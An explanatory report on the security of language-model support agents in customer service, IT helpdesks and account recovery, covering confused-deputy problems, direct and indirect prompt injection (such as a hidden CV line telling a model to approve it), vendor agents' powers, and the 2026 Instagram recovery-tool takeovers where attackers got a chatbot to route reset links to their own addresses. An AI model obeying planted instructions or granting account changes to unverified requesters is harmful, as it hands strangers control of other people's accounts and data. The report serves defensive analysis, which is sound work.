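# Security of language-model agents in customer support, IT helpdesks and account recovery

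## What a support agent is and how an attacker can reach it

A support agent is a program in which a language model talks with a company's customers or employees and can use other programs to act on their behalf, for instance to send a password reset link, look up an order or change the phone number on an account. Much of this work used to require a person at a helpdesk or in a call centre. Engineers train the language model on very large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and it writes each reply one token at a time. The model can only produce text by itself, so it acts through tool calls. It writes a request in an agreed format, and the surrounding software passes the request to another system, which carries it out.

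Older support chatbots follow a script, which may be a list of answers or a tree in which one choice leads to the returns policy and another to a form. Whatever a customer types, the chatbot can only respond in ways its designers wrote. According to *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), earlier software agents in general relied on predefined rules and limited pattern recognition, while those built on language models can adapt to new situations without extensive retraining. A support agent built on a language model can therefore handle requests its designers never thought of. That is a large part of its appeal, but it also means that nobody can list in advance all the messages that might lead to a given tool call.

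### One request, step by step

Suppose someone writes in an online shop's chat, "I lost access to my email, please change it." The details differ between products, but the request usually passes through six stages.

1. The message arrives. All the company has is text: the request, the name of an account and, a line later, a new address. The sender supplied every word, and the sender could be anyone with a browser. Had the customer logged in first, the server would also hold a session, a record that this browser has passed a login, and nobody can produce that just by typing.

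2. The company checks identity. A sound check asks for something that the account's owner arranged earlier, such as a one-time passcode (a short code, valid once) that goes to the phone number on file. The company then relies on the phone still being in the owner's hands. A weak check asks for a birth date or an order number, which a relative or a buyer of leaked data could supply just as well. It also matters where the check runs. If a separate program compares the code and records the result, the conversation cannot alter that result. If the model runs the check itself, "verified" is one more line of text.

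3. The software assembles the model's input. The company's own instructions go in, then the conversation, the customer's record, and perhaps old tickets and help pages. The company wrote the instructions. Customers filled in parts of the record, and some of the tickets began as emails from strangers.

4. The model produces a tool call. It names an operation, an account and a new address, and the last two go back to what the sender typed. The software that forwards the call relies on the model having the right account and on the identity check having come first.

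5. The back-end system, in this case the customer database, makes the change. What it sees is a valid login belonging to the agent. Unless it also demands evidence that this customer passed the check for this account, it has no ground for refusing.

6. The reply goes out. It may contain data that the back-end system returned, so the chat window is a way out as well as a way in. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents*, a guide for developers, gives the example of a lookup agent that an attacker tricks into sending raw customer records where it should have sent a summary.

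Security engineers call the set of such openings the attack surface. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *attack surface* as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. The attack surface of the shop's agent includes the message box, the phone number on file, the free-text fields in a customer's profile, the old tickets and the agent's reply.

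### Whose permission the agent uses

The request requires two checks, which people often confuse. Authentication establishes who is asking. NIST's *Glossary* of digital identity terms describes it as a process in which a claimant proves possession and control of an authenticator (a password, a phone, a security key) that belongs with the account. Authorisation is the decision whether that person may have this particular thing done to this particular account. A customer who logs in as Ana and then asks for a change to Ben's account is authenticated but not authorised. An agent that checks only the login lets every customer act on every other customer's account.

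Authorisation matters most for privileged actions, the operations that change who controls an account, move money, disclose private data or grant access. Even changing an email address is a privileged action, because the shop will send the next password reset link to the new address.

The back-end system in the walk-through saw the agent's login, not the customer's. The agent logs in with a service account, which is an account that belongs to a program. According to Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview*, an application that logs in this way can access every resource that the service account has permission to access. A support agent has to serve all customers, so the simplest arrangement is a service account that can edit every customer's record. The agent therefore has far more access than a customer, who may edit only her own record, and an attacker's task is to get the agent to use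 that access for him.

Hardy (1988) named this situation in *The Confused Deputy*, with what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked the compiler's permissions, so the billing information was lost. Hardy concludes that the compiler was acting for two parties, with authority from each, and had no way to keep the two authorities apart. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until someone gave the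 compiler permission to write in the system directory.

Nobody had to deceive the compiler, and a support agent has the same defect, even before anyone tries to trick its model, if it takes an account name from the conversation and looks it up with its own all-customers login. The model adds a second weakness because it can be tricked. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He argues that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, but can only reduce the likelihood and damage of an attack on a language model. He measures that damage by the worst an attacker could do with direct control of the agent's tools. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) also links prompt injection to confused-deputy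 attacks. It sorts the risks of language-model applications under older web-security headings, and places excessive autonomy with unauthorised actions.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can type the text to the agent (direct injection) or place it in something the agent will read later, without taking part in the conversation (indirect injection). David C illustrates indirect injection with a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model follows the instruction. In a shop, the same line could be hidden in a delivery note or an attached invoice.

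Databases once had a very similar problem. In SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this completely with a parameterised query, which fixes the command beforehand and leaves a slot for the customer's value. The database engine never executes what the customer types into the slot.

A language model has no such slot. The notation in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) shows why. Let *p* be the developer's prompt, *d* the user's data and ‖ the joining of two strings end to end. The system then computes

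F(*p* ‖ *d*)

where F is the model. F takes a single argument. The place where *p* stops and *d* begins is not part of it, so any two ways of dividing the same string give F exactly the same input.

Developers do mark the boundary by labelling the company's instructions, the user's turn and the output of tools. These labels help, but they enter the same stream as everything else, and the model has only learned to give them weight. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) judges delimiters, role labels and written warnings to be useful practice but not a hard security boundary. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how models internally represent who is speaking, and found that they rely more on how a passage sounds than on its label. Injected text that imitated a trusted source occupied the same region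 of the model's internal representation as text that actually came from that source. One family of such imitations succeeded in 60% of attempts against leading models, from a baseline near zero, and the degree of confusion, measured before the model had produced any tokens, predicted whether an attack would succeed.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026), a preprint, offers a proof that better training alone cannot close the gap entirely. Models turn every token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in the same way for instructions and data. The preprint claims that perfect prevention is mathematically impossible as long as nothing outside this shared space enforces a separation. A model that failed to resist one attack in ten million would still count as imperfect, so the proof leaves open how often attacks work in practice. It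 also leaves open what a designer can achieve with enforcement outside the model. Ordinary computers keep code and data in one memory too, and they depend on outside enforcement to tell the two apart.

OpenAI said of the agent in its Atlas browser that prompt injection, much like scams and social engineering on the web, is "unlikely to ever ..." (Fortune, 2025). The Decoder, a technology news site, objected to that comparison, and for support agents there is good reason to distinguish prompt injection from scams and social engineering.

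### Four ways to the same changed address

Say that an attacker wants the shop to replace the email address on Ana's account with his own. He has four quite different routes.

| Route | What the attacker does | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | Types text in the chat that poses as an instruction from the company and relaxes the identity rule | The model takes a customer's words for the operator's |
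| Indirect prompt injection | Plants such text in a ticket, profile field or document that the agent reads while serving someone else | The model takes material it was only meant to read for an order |
| Social engineering | Claims to be Ana, with a stolen phone and a flight to catch | The model accepts a false story, or bends a rule under pressure |
| Ordinary software bug | Makes a plain request that the program behind the agent ought to refuse | The program omits a check, such as whether the passcode belongs to this account |

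Real cases are easier to sort if we imagine replacing the model with a web form or a human clerk. If the attack would still work through a web form connected to the same back-end system, the fault is an ordinary bug that a programmer can repair completely. A clerk may well believe the story about the stolen phone but would usually not obey the planted text, because a clerk who finds an instruction in a customer's delivery note knows that the customer wrote it.

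The table's categories are not fully distinct. NIST defines social engineering in terms of deceiving an individual, so applying the term to models stretches it for convenience. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, by contrast, classes prompt injection as a type of social engineering, carried out by a third party who is neither the user nor the AI. That definition covers only indirect injection, not attacks that customers type themselves. OpenAI also reports, in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), that the most effective real-world injections it sees increasingly resemble social engineering more than crude attempts to override the instructions. One attack can also use two routes, as when a false story gets the model to make a tool call and a missing check lets the call through.

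Still, how the attack is labelled determines who has to fix what. "Someone tricked the AI" suggests retraining the model, which would not fix a database that never checked whose account it was changing. Any interpretation of the April and May 2026 takeovers through Instagram's account recovery tool depends on this distinction.

### Why account recovery is the sensitive part

The request about the lost email could mean two things. The customer may still be able to log in with a password and a code from her phone and only want a new address on file, in which case the shop can ask her to log in. Or the mailbox may have been her only way back into the account, and she cannot prove who she is in the usual way. Only the second case is account recovery, which NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) treat separately from authentication and give its own rules. The guidelines apply to people dealing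 with US government systems, so no shop has to follow them, but they show what a careful procedure contains.

NIST recognises four methods of account recovery: a code the owner saved when opening the account, a code sent to an address already on file, a code sent to a trusted associate the owner named in advance, and a repeat of the original identity check. All four rely on something that existed before the owner lost access. A code the organisation sends must have at least six digits, which gives a million possibilities, so NIST also requires a limit on guesses. Organisations may add their own methods only after a documented risk analysis. NIST's example of such a method is a conversation with one of the organisation's agents.

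NIST requires an organisation to send a confirmation code to a new recovery address and get the code back before accepting the address. This shows that the person asking can read the mailbox, but not that they own the account. An attacker who supplies his own mailbox will always pass, so the organisation must require proof of ownership as well. NIST also requires the organisation to notify the owner after every recovery. It must support at least two notification addresses per account, and if the only one on file is the address that received the recovery code, it must also send a letter by post. Otherwise, an owner who has lost control of that mailbox would never see the warning.

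Account recovery exists to let in people who lack the normal proof of identity, which makes it attractive to attackers. Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof besides the password, protects an account only against people who go through the login. If the shop will change the email address on Ana's account for anyone who knows her birth date, an attacker who knows it can take over the account even if she uses a hardware key. The attacker can then register a new password and phone to lock Ana out. Criminals had learned this from human helpdesks before companies put models there.

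A company can decline to take the risk. According to an article by IDPro, an association of digital identity professionals, a Reddit user who loses the password, the second-factor devices and the backup codes loses the account, without recourse. The article does not call this policy wrong, because the right balance depends on the threats a service faces. A bank or an employer can hardly adopt the same policy, so somebody has to decide the exceptional cases.

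## Which jobs and powers support agents have been given

Vendors of support software document the individual tool calls their agents can make and often which checks are on by default. This documentation is the best public record of what support agents could do in 2025 and 2026, but it only describes the available features, and a particular buyer may have enabled all of them or very few.

### Refunds, orders and customer profiles

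Salesforce, which mainly sells customer-record software, offers agents under the name Agentforce. The standard actions listed in its training unit *Explore Use Cases for Agentforce for Service* include fetching a customer's details, resetting a password, updating a contact record and cancelling an order. Under the sample instruction for password resets, the agent should always ask the customer to verify through a phone number first and then an email address. The instruction doesn't specify whether the agent sends a code to the phone or only compares the number with the record, which would be a weak check. Salesforce adds that private tasks, such as making purchases or changing appointment details, need further configuration before the agent goes live.

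Salesforce's *Improve Service with AI Agents* describes an agent that can cancel an order at any point before delivery, change its shipping address or payment details, and exchange an item for one of a different price, adjusting what the customer pays. A company that wants limits, such as sending cancellations above a certain sum to staff, has to devise and set them up itself.

Intercom makes a chat window called the Messenger for other companies' websites and apps, and an agent called Fin. According to Intercom's *Fin Procedures*, Fin can issue refunds, update addresses and cancel orders within one conversation, through connections to systems such as Stripe (payments) and Shopify (online shops). A company using Fin writes the procedure in ordinary language and adds conditions or code where precision matters. Intercom's *Fin Procedures explained* presents it as an advantage that Fin can revisit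 or skip steps as the conversation changes. This helps when a customer changes her mind halfway through a return, but skipping the identity check would be a serious fault, so that check belongs in the coded conditions or outside the procedure altogether.

Intercom warns that if a company leaves authentication off, malicious actors could perform unauthorised actions or trigger data connectors, the prepared requests through which Fin reads and changes data in other systems. Logging in to the Messenger covers only the Messenger, so Intercom recommends a one-time passcode for customers who write by email. According to Sher's *Secure Data connectors with One-Time Passcode*, the company turns this check on separately for each connector. The customer has three attempts to enter a six-digit code, and a correct code also covers any other connector that Fin triggers for the same person in the next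 30 minutes.

A correct passcode still leaves open whose data Fin will fetch. Intercom describes three ways for it to fetch the wrong person's:

- Someone alters a user ID stored with the conversation, if the company has left that field open to changes from the Messenger.
- Someone simply gives Fin a value, such as an order number, that belongs to another customer's account.
- Fin hallucinates such a value, meaning that the model makes it up, and the value happens to be another customer's.

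The third involves no attacker, and Intercom calls its risk low but not zero. For the second and third, Intercom recommends that the server holding the data check authorisation, which Hardy's compiler did not do.

Zendesk, another large vendor of support software, says its customer-facing agents can run a procedure autonomously, although the company using them decides which topics stay with a fixed script. A second product, auto assist, works beside support staff. It proposes an action, such as refunding a Shopify order, and a member of staff approves it before it runs. A company can mark actions it has built itself as "pre-approved", and those run without staff approval.

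Zendesk lists two risks of pre-approving an action: it may run earlier or later than the procedure specifies, and it may run before its conditions are met. Zendesk therefore recommends pre-approval for actions that only read data, and says that staff should continue to handle refunds. It also considers an action suitable for pre-approval if staff nearly always accept it. This second criterion is weaker than it looks, because a high acceptance rate reflects requests from ordinary customers, and a competent fraudster will make his request look like theirs. Zendesk also warns that, as with service accounts, the connection behind a custom action may have wider access than either the staff or the customers.

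### Passwords, second factors and access at work

ServiceNow sells software that employers use to manage IT and HR requests from staff. In February 2026 it launched an agent for first-line IT support, the Level 1 Service Desk AI Specialist. Stone (2026), in *ServiceNow Launches Autonomous Workforce and EmployeeWorks*, lists password resets, account unlocks, VPN problems and software access among the agent's jobs. TechTarget observes that some enterprises had already become comfortable with automating such routine tasks during an earlier wave of IT tools.

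According to ServiceNow's product listing, the specialist reads the incident, searches help articles and past incidents for a fix, and scores its own proposed answer. If the score is high enough, it proceeds. Otherwise, it keeps searching or hands the incident to support staff. The employer chooses between an "autopilot" mode, in which the specialist posts resolutions directly, and a "copilot" mode, in which a person approves them first. The score measures how well an answer fits the reported problem and doesn't verify the identity of the person reporting it, so the help article on password resets can be a perfect match for a fraudulent request.

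The same listing records a flaw, since fixed, in ServiceNow's Catalog Agent, which orders items employees may request, such as software licences. The agent used to run with every role of the session that started it, so a prompt injection in a high-privilege session could make it submit requests with those privileges, a confused deputy problem. ServiceNow fixed this by limiting the agent to two roles, which required no change to the model.

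Employees can also reset passwords by phone. The agent in ServiceNow's *Password reset AI voice agent* (August 2026) finds out which application the caller means, asks how they want to receive the reset link, and then sends it by email or text message or reads it out. If the caller is an impostor, a link sent to the address on file still reaches the account's owner, but when the agent reads the link aloud, only a check earlier in the call or on the page behind the link can stop the impostor. Caller verification is configured separately, and one option is an emailed code. ServiceNow's *Email One-time passwords (OTP) authentication* rates such a code as medium assurance and unsuitable as the only factor for sensitive operations. A companion voice agent, described in ServiceNow's *Submit account unlock catalog AI voice agent*, asks which account to unlock, confirms it with the caller and submits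 the request.

Agents built for administrators have further powers. ServiceNow's *AI agents and agentic workflows in Simplified IT Service Management* describes one that creates groups, manages users and assigns roles, and another that guides an administrator through setting up single sign-on, which lets people use one login for many applications. Fewer people can reach these agents, but someone who could steer the first might give themselves an administrator's role. The second deals with which outside service the organisation trusts to confirm logins.

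That outside service is an identity provider, such as Okta or Microsoft Entra. It holds an organisation's accounts and confirms employees' identities to the organisation's other applications, so a reset there affects all those applications at once. Support agents reach identity providers through integrations. ServiceNow's *Set up Password Reset integration with Okta* describes one for passwords. *IdP MFA Reset*, from the helpdesk-agent vendor Harmony, describes an agent that resets second factors in Okta, Entra, Google Workspace and JumpCloud. The agent emails the employee a one-time passcode, which the employee enters in a direct message. It then lists the employee's registered devices and removes the ones the employee selects. In Okta, the employee next receives a link for registering a new device.

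No one in IT has to approve a second-factor reset by Harmony's agent, which "uses identity verification instead of approval workflow," according to Harmony's documentation. An approval step exists but is off by default. Harmony says its password-reset agent also needs no approval and also accepts an emailed code, or a confirmation in Okta's phone app. If a company chooses the emailed code for both, an intruder who can read an employee's mailbox and answer their direct messages, perhaps on a laptop left logged in, could replace both the password and the second factor and so defeat two-factor authentication. ServiceNow and Harmony evidently disagree about how far to trust an emailed code.

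Microsoft took another approach with its Employee Self-Service agent, which answers HR and IT questions and connects to systems such as Workday, SAP and ServiceNow. According to Microsoft, the agent acts under the employee's own identity, with permissions limited to what the employee's role requires, and the connected systems log each action under that employee's name. An impostor who manipulated the agent could therefore do no more than the employee could. The agent can still make mistakes within those permissions. Microsoft cautions that it might give an employee the manager's company code as the employee's own unless its instructions rule that out. This arrangement is safer, but it requires the employee to be logged in, so it cannot replace the agents that handle account recovery for people who have lost their password and phone.

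Some agents have very few powers. Microsoft's IT helpdesk template answers questions from a company's help pages and opens a ticket for someone else to handle if it has no answer. At Salesforce, employees can ask an agent in the workplace chat program Slack for equipment, a software licence or access to a file server. A request for server access carries more risk than one for equipment such as a monitor, because it can expose every document on the server.

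### The powers side by side

Meta offers account recovery to the general public through its AI support assistant. According to Meta's *Customer support*, the assistant resets passwords, changes contact information and helps people regain access, even when they are logged out in selected US and Canadian cases. The table compares this with the other jobs. "None listed" means that the vendor's description of the job includes no approval step, though a company may still add one.

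| Job | Tool the agent calls | Privileged action | Harm if misused | Can the company undo it? | Must staff approve by default? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a customer | Get Customer Details (Salesforce) | Discloses private data | A stranger learns a customer's details | No | None listed |
| Refund an order, with staff | Shopify refund (Zendesk) | Moves money | The shop loses the money | Sometimes, if it can recover the payment | Yes |
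| Refund an order, without staff | Data connector (Intercom) | Moves money | The same, possibly many times over | Sometimes | None listed |
| Change an order | Order update (Salesforce) | Redirects goods or payment | Goods go to the attacker | Until dispatch | None listed |
| Reset an employee's password | Send password reset link (ServiceNow) | Changes who controls an account | The attacker logs in as the employee | The password yes, copied files no | None listed |
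| Unlock an account | Account-unlock request (ServiceNow) | Reopens an account | Someone guessing the password can continue | Yes | None listed; the caller confirms |
| Remove a second factor | MFA device reset (Harmony) | Weakens or changes the login | The attacker registers his own phone | The device yes, copied files no | No; optional |
| Give software access | Catalogue request (ServiceNow) | Grants access | An outsider uses an internal system | The access yes, copied files no | The employer chooses |
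| Manage users and roles | Group and role assignment (ServiceNow) | Grants access | The attacker gains an administrator's powers | The role yes, what he did with it perhaps not | The employer can require it |
| Recover a consumer account | Password reset, contact change (Meta) | Changes who controls an account | The owner loses the account | Yes, if the owner can prove it is hers | None listed |

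Whether a human must approve an agent's actions is mostly a setting. ServiceNow lets builders choose supervised execution for each tool and suggests it for sensitive or critical actions (*Add tools and information to an AI agent*). In multi-agent workflows that developers write in code, ServiceNow's default is "copilot", so a human is involved unless the developer changes the setting (*Building AI Agents Guide*). Atlassian lets administrators decide whether its helpdesk agent asks team members before acting or acts alone (*Execution modes in Request Resolver*).

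The column on undoing an action overstates how easily a company can reverse some actions, because it can reverse only those it notices. A wrong refund eventually shows up in the accounts, but reading a customer's record without changing it leaves only a line in a log. The lookup is the only action in the table that nobody can undo, though it looks the least harmful, and it often gives an attacker the information needed for the next request.

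### How many companies use them

Product announcements are a poor guide to actual use. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. That figure covers agents of every kind, from those that write code to those that reset passwords, so the share of these firms scaling support agents is at most 40% and could be much lower. The figure also doesn't show how many of those agents can perform a privileged action.

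The vendors' own numbers are higher and harder to interpret. Stone reports ServiceNow's claim that its tool already handles over 90% of its own employees' IT requests. The engineers who built the tool work at the same company, and "handles" might mean solving a problem or only sending it to the right queue. By May 2026, ServiceNow was also selling tools for HR, finance, legal work, procurement and security, including what Fortune (2026) described as specialists that complete whole business processes without human intervention.

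Microsoft uses its Employee Self-Service agent internally in areas that it says generate millions of queries and support cases a year. That figure measures demand for help, which predates the agent, rather than how much of that demand the agent meets. Meta said in March 2026 that most people who gave feedback on its assistant reported a positive experience, but only some users give feedback, and an attacker whom the assistant helped could also report a positive experience.

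Companies may deploy support agents well before giving them much power. Intercom advises companies to start its agent, Fin, with no connections to other systems, then let it look things up, and only later let it change anything, usually after people have learned to trust it. If companies follow that pattern, many support agents would be answering questions today and issuing refunds in a year or two. Intercom's guidance is advice rather than a survey, so the number of agents at each stage remains unknown.

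### How routes add up

A small calculation shows why it matters where a company puts its checks. Suppose an invented firm has one support agent that takes input from five sources: chat, email, phone, old tickets and help pages. The agent holds five tools, which look up a customer record, issue a refund, change contact details, reset a password and unlock an account. Text from any source enters the model's input, and the model can call any tool, so there are

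5 sources × 5 tools = 25 routes

from something an outsider may have written to something the firm would regret.

The firm could put a filter on each of the five sources, such as incoming email. Each filter would have to recognise illegitimate attempts at all five actions, such as a refund or a password reset, in whatever words a stranger chose. Together the filters would have to cover 25 routes, and a gap in any filter would leave a route open. Alternatively, the firm could put an authorisation check in front of each of the five tools. Each check works the same way whichever source the request came from.

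The difference grows as the firm adds sources and tools. If it adds a messaging app as a sixth source, there are 30 routes. The app needs a filter that covers five of them, while the number of checks at the tools stays at five. If the firm instead adds a sixth tool, there are also 30 routes, and it needs one more check at the tools, but all five filters must cover the new tool too. A firm may also add a source unintentionally, such as a field in the customer record that customers fill in themselves.

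These figures count routes and don't measure how likely an attack is. Some of the 25 may be closed in practice, for example because only the firm's own staff can edit its help pages, while attackers may try others every day. Going from 25 routes to 30 does not make an attack 20% more likely, since one poorly protected route can be more dangerous than all the others combined. Five checks are also not necessarily less work than five filters. A check in front of the refund tool needs evidence of who is asking, which is much easier to get from a logged-in chat than from a phone call. Intercom's products use both arrangements. The Messenger login protects one source, and a passcode protects individual connectors, although one code can work for several connectors within a 30-minute window.

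Filters are still somewhat useful because they can discard crude attempts before the model reads them. But a firm that relied on filters alone would need them to catch every attempt.

### What multiplies a single weakness

The number of routes is fixed once the agent is set up. What happens on each route depends on several differences between an automated service and a staffed desk with opening hours.

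The plainest power given to support agents is constant availability. Meta (2026) promises support around the clock, typically with a reply in under five seconds, and ServiceNow's specialist also runs continuously, according to Lagonsin (2026) in *ServiceNow unveils Autonomous Workforce & EmployeeWorks*. This helps customers who need support at night, but it also lets an attacker choose an hour when the account's owner is asleep and few security staff are working. If a takeover takes two minutes and the owner doesn't see the warning email until morning, the warning comes too late to prevent it.

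Retries matter more than they first appear to. Say that a false story persuades an agent once in a hundred attempts, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^*n*

which comes to about 63% for 100 attempts. Real attempts are not independent. A model that rejects a story will often reject it again, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may improve his odds as he goes. But the formula shows how a rate that sounds reassuring stops being so when nobody counts the attempts.

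A limit on attempts has to apply to the account and to whoever is trying, not just to the current conversation. Three guesses at a six-digit code have a three-in-a-million chance of success, but an attacker who could keep starting over with a fresh code would have an even chance after about 231,000 rounds. The owner would probably notice that many emails, but a patient attacker could spread the rounds across thousands of accounts and need to get into only one. ServiceNow's specialist has a default maximum of ten interactions with a requester, which stops a conversation from going on forever but doesn't necessarily stop the same person from opening another ticket.

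One configuration serves every customer, so a check left out of it is missing for every account. Someone who finds a request that works on one account can try it on the next without having to find a new person to deceive. A flaw in the vendor's product can affect many organizations. The Catalog Agent's excessive roles came with the software, so each employer that used the affected version had the same weakness until it installed the repair.

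Finally, agents can call other agents. ServiceNow describes its service desk specialist as a coordinated team of agents with separate roles. In the invented firm, suppose that the support agent may also call a billing agent that has three tools. The five original sources now lead to eight tools, so the 25 routes become 40, although the support agent has gained only the ability to call the billing agent. The billing agent may have been built for requests from the accounts department, with checks designed for those requests. It now also receives requests that began as a stranger's email, and it cannot distinguish them from the accounts department's requests unless the support agent passes on who asked and what that person proved.

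ServiceNow's voice agents for password resets and account unlocks have settings that allow access for other vendors' agents and for ServiceNow's own AI specialists. Both settings are off by default. The risk that an agent will recruit a more powerful one is a practical concern in systems employers already run, where the defaults have not always been this restrictive.

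## Instagram's account recovery tool, April to May 2026

For about six weeks in the spring of 2026, attackers could take over many Instagram accounts by asking an AI-assisted recovery tool to send password reset links to their own email addresses. Instagram's owner, Meta, later had to explain the fault to state attorneys general, so its explanation is public and can be compared with what the attackers showed and reporters found.

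### What Meta had promised

On 4 December 2025, Meta announced in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* that it was testing an AI support assistant on Facebook and might bring it to its other apps. It also described a new recovery process for Facebook and Instagram, with simpler verification, better recognition of a user's usual device and familiar locations, and an optional selfie video. Meta said the relative success rate of hacked account recovery had risen by more than 30% in the US and Canada that year. It gave no starting rate, so a 30% relative rise could mean going from 20% to 26% or from 60% to 78%. The figure also covers only owners who regained access, not strangers who gained access the same way.

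After the incident, Meta told the New York Times that its automated agents had increased the number of users recovering hacked accounts in those two countries by 30% (Isaac and Tan, 2026, *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*). If this is the same as the December figure, the assistant can hardly have contributed much to the increase, since Meta was still testing it on Facebook at the time.

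The assistant reached both apps on 19 March 2026, in every country where Meta's general chatbot, Meta AI, was available. Meta promised to resolve account problems "from start to finish" and advertised "Solutions, not just suggestions". However, it said that the assistant could carry out requests such as password resets within Facebook, and would do so on Instagram "in the future". In selected cases in the US and Canada, Meta had also begun offering the assistant to people who could not log in to either app.

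As examples of decisions in which people would keep a key role, Meta named appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement, but not account recovery. The same post described how a newer AI system had prevented an account takeover by detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. The attackers on Instagram took care to hide that they were in a new location.

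### From the first resets to the shutdown

Meta's entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), addressed to affected users, gives the same dates as the beginning and end of the incident period.

Some people may have known of the flaw earlier. According to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026), 404 Media found that Telegram users had been discussing it since March. Two versions of the New York Times report differ on when hackers discovered the bug. The passage reproduced in GigaLaw's *Hackers Exploit Instagram Bug to Change Passwords for 34,000 Accounts* gives March, while a later reprint gives May. A March discovery is compatible with Meta's date if 17 April is only the first misuse that Meta could trace.

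On 31 May, word of the method spread through several Telegram channels, and pro-Iran hackers released a video of it, as Krebs on Security (2026) reported. Meta says it identified the exploitation that day and disabled the tool at once, but it has not said how it found out. The timing suggests that publicity alerted the company after its own monitoring had missed the resets for six weeks.

Press coverage began on 1 June with 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the same day that the company had resolved the issue. But on 2 June more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the same Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026). Neither the users' reports nor the members' claims are strong evidence that the flaw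 was still open. Members of those channels were selling stolen usernames, which gave them a reason to claim the method still worked. Some users may only have noticed on 2 June that they had lost an account over the weekend, and others may have been locked out by Meta, which locked affected accounts on 1 June.

The best-known victims were the cosmetics chain Sephora, the home security company SimpliSafe, and John Bentivegna, chief master sergeant of the US Space Force. The White House account from Barack Obama's presidency, which had not posted since 2017, may have been another. Meta confirmed to reporters that someone had hacked the account but disputed that they had used this method.

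Meta sent its notices to the attorneys general on 5 June. Claim Depot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) lists Maine and Vermont among the recipients, and Nebraska also received one.

### The comparison that was missing

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), the letter to Nebraska's attorney general, gives the fullest official explanation. People locked out of Instagram could ask the tool, which Meta calls High Touch Support (HTS), to email them a password reset link. The system should have checked that the address they supplied matched the one on the account. Because of a bug in what Meta calls a separate code path, it did not, and the link went to whatever address the requester had given.

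The missing check is small enough to write on one line. Let *a* be the account, *e* the email address that the requester supplies, and *R*(*a*) the set of addresses on file for that account. The rule should have been

send the link to *e* only if *e* ∈ *R*(*a*)

and the system left out everything after "only if". Suppose Ana has one address on file, and a stranger names her account and gives his own mailbox. His address is not in the set, so the software should refuse, however he words the request. An even simpler design would ignore *e* and send the link only to an address already in *R*(*a*).

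*Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by tricking Meta AI support chatbot* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026), published by TechCrunch, reports that the hacker in the video received a verification code by email and gave it to the chatbot. TechCrunch was able to confirm that the code had arrived because the mailbox shown in the video was public. Passing this check proved only that the hacker could read his own mailbox, as with the confirmation code in NIST's rules.

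Location did not help either, because the attackers reportedly used a VPN to appear to be near the account owner's home. A VPN is a service that makes a connection appear to come from somewhere else. Although a login from an unfamiliar country is a good reason for suspicion, one from the owner's city is poor evidence of ownership, because many other people live there and anyone can fake being there. Meta has not said whether the system also factored in that the request came from an unfamiliar device.

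Meta's letter and the press reports describe the process differently, and the difference affects what counts as a repair. In the letter, the tool sends a reset link to the wrong address. In the accounts by 404 Media, Krebs on Security and TechCrunch, the attacker asks the chatbot to link a new email address to the account, which then allows a password reset. These may be two descriptions of one process, but a request for a reset link and a request to add an address need different checks. Someone adding a new address will always give one that is not on file, so comparing it with the address on file would refuse every honest customer along with every thief. A tool that grants such requests needs some other proof that the person owns the account.

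Meta promised in the letter to check email addresses against existing account information before starting any password reset. That would fix the vulnerability, but it would limit the tool's use for the owners who find account recovery hardest. Those who have lost access to their old mailbox and have nothing else on file would get no further than they would with an ordinary "forgot password" page.

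### How many people

The Maine entry lists 20,225 affected people, 30 of them in Maine. In its letter to Nebraska, Meta reported 37 in that state and said it had counted users whose password someone had reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose account an unauthorised person had probably entered. Meta calls the number an upper bound because some of these people may have used the tool to get back into their own accounts. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (This Week in Security) instead presented the number as a minimum, saying that Meta had notified "at least" 20,225 people.

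The 20,225 accounts average about 460 a day over the 44 days from 17 April to 31 May, or about one every three minutes. The average is a poor guide to any particular day. If a few people used the flaw quietly until the method spread on Telegram, most of the takeovers could have come in the last weekend.

Claim Depot assumed that all 20,225 victims were in the United States. That claim is not in the Maine form, and the state figures make it doubtful. Maine and Nebraska together have about 3.4 million inhabitants, roughly 1% of the US population, so if 20,225 American victims were spread evenly, about 200 would live in those two states, but Meta reported 67. Either many victims lived abroad or the attackers preferred accounts from other parts of the country, which is possible if they were looking for celebrities and large companies.

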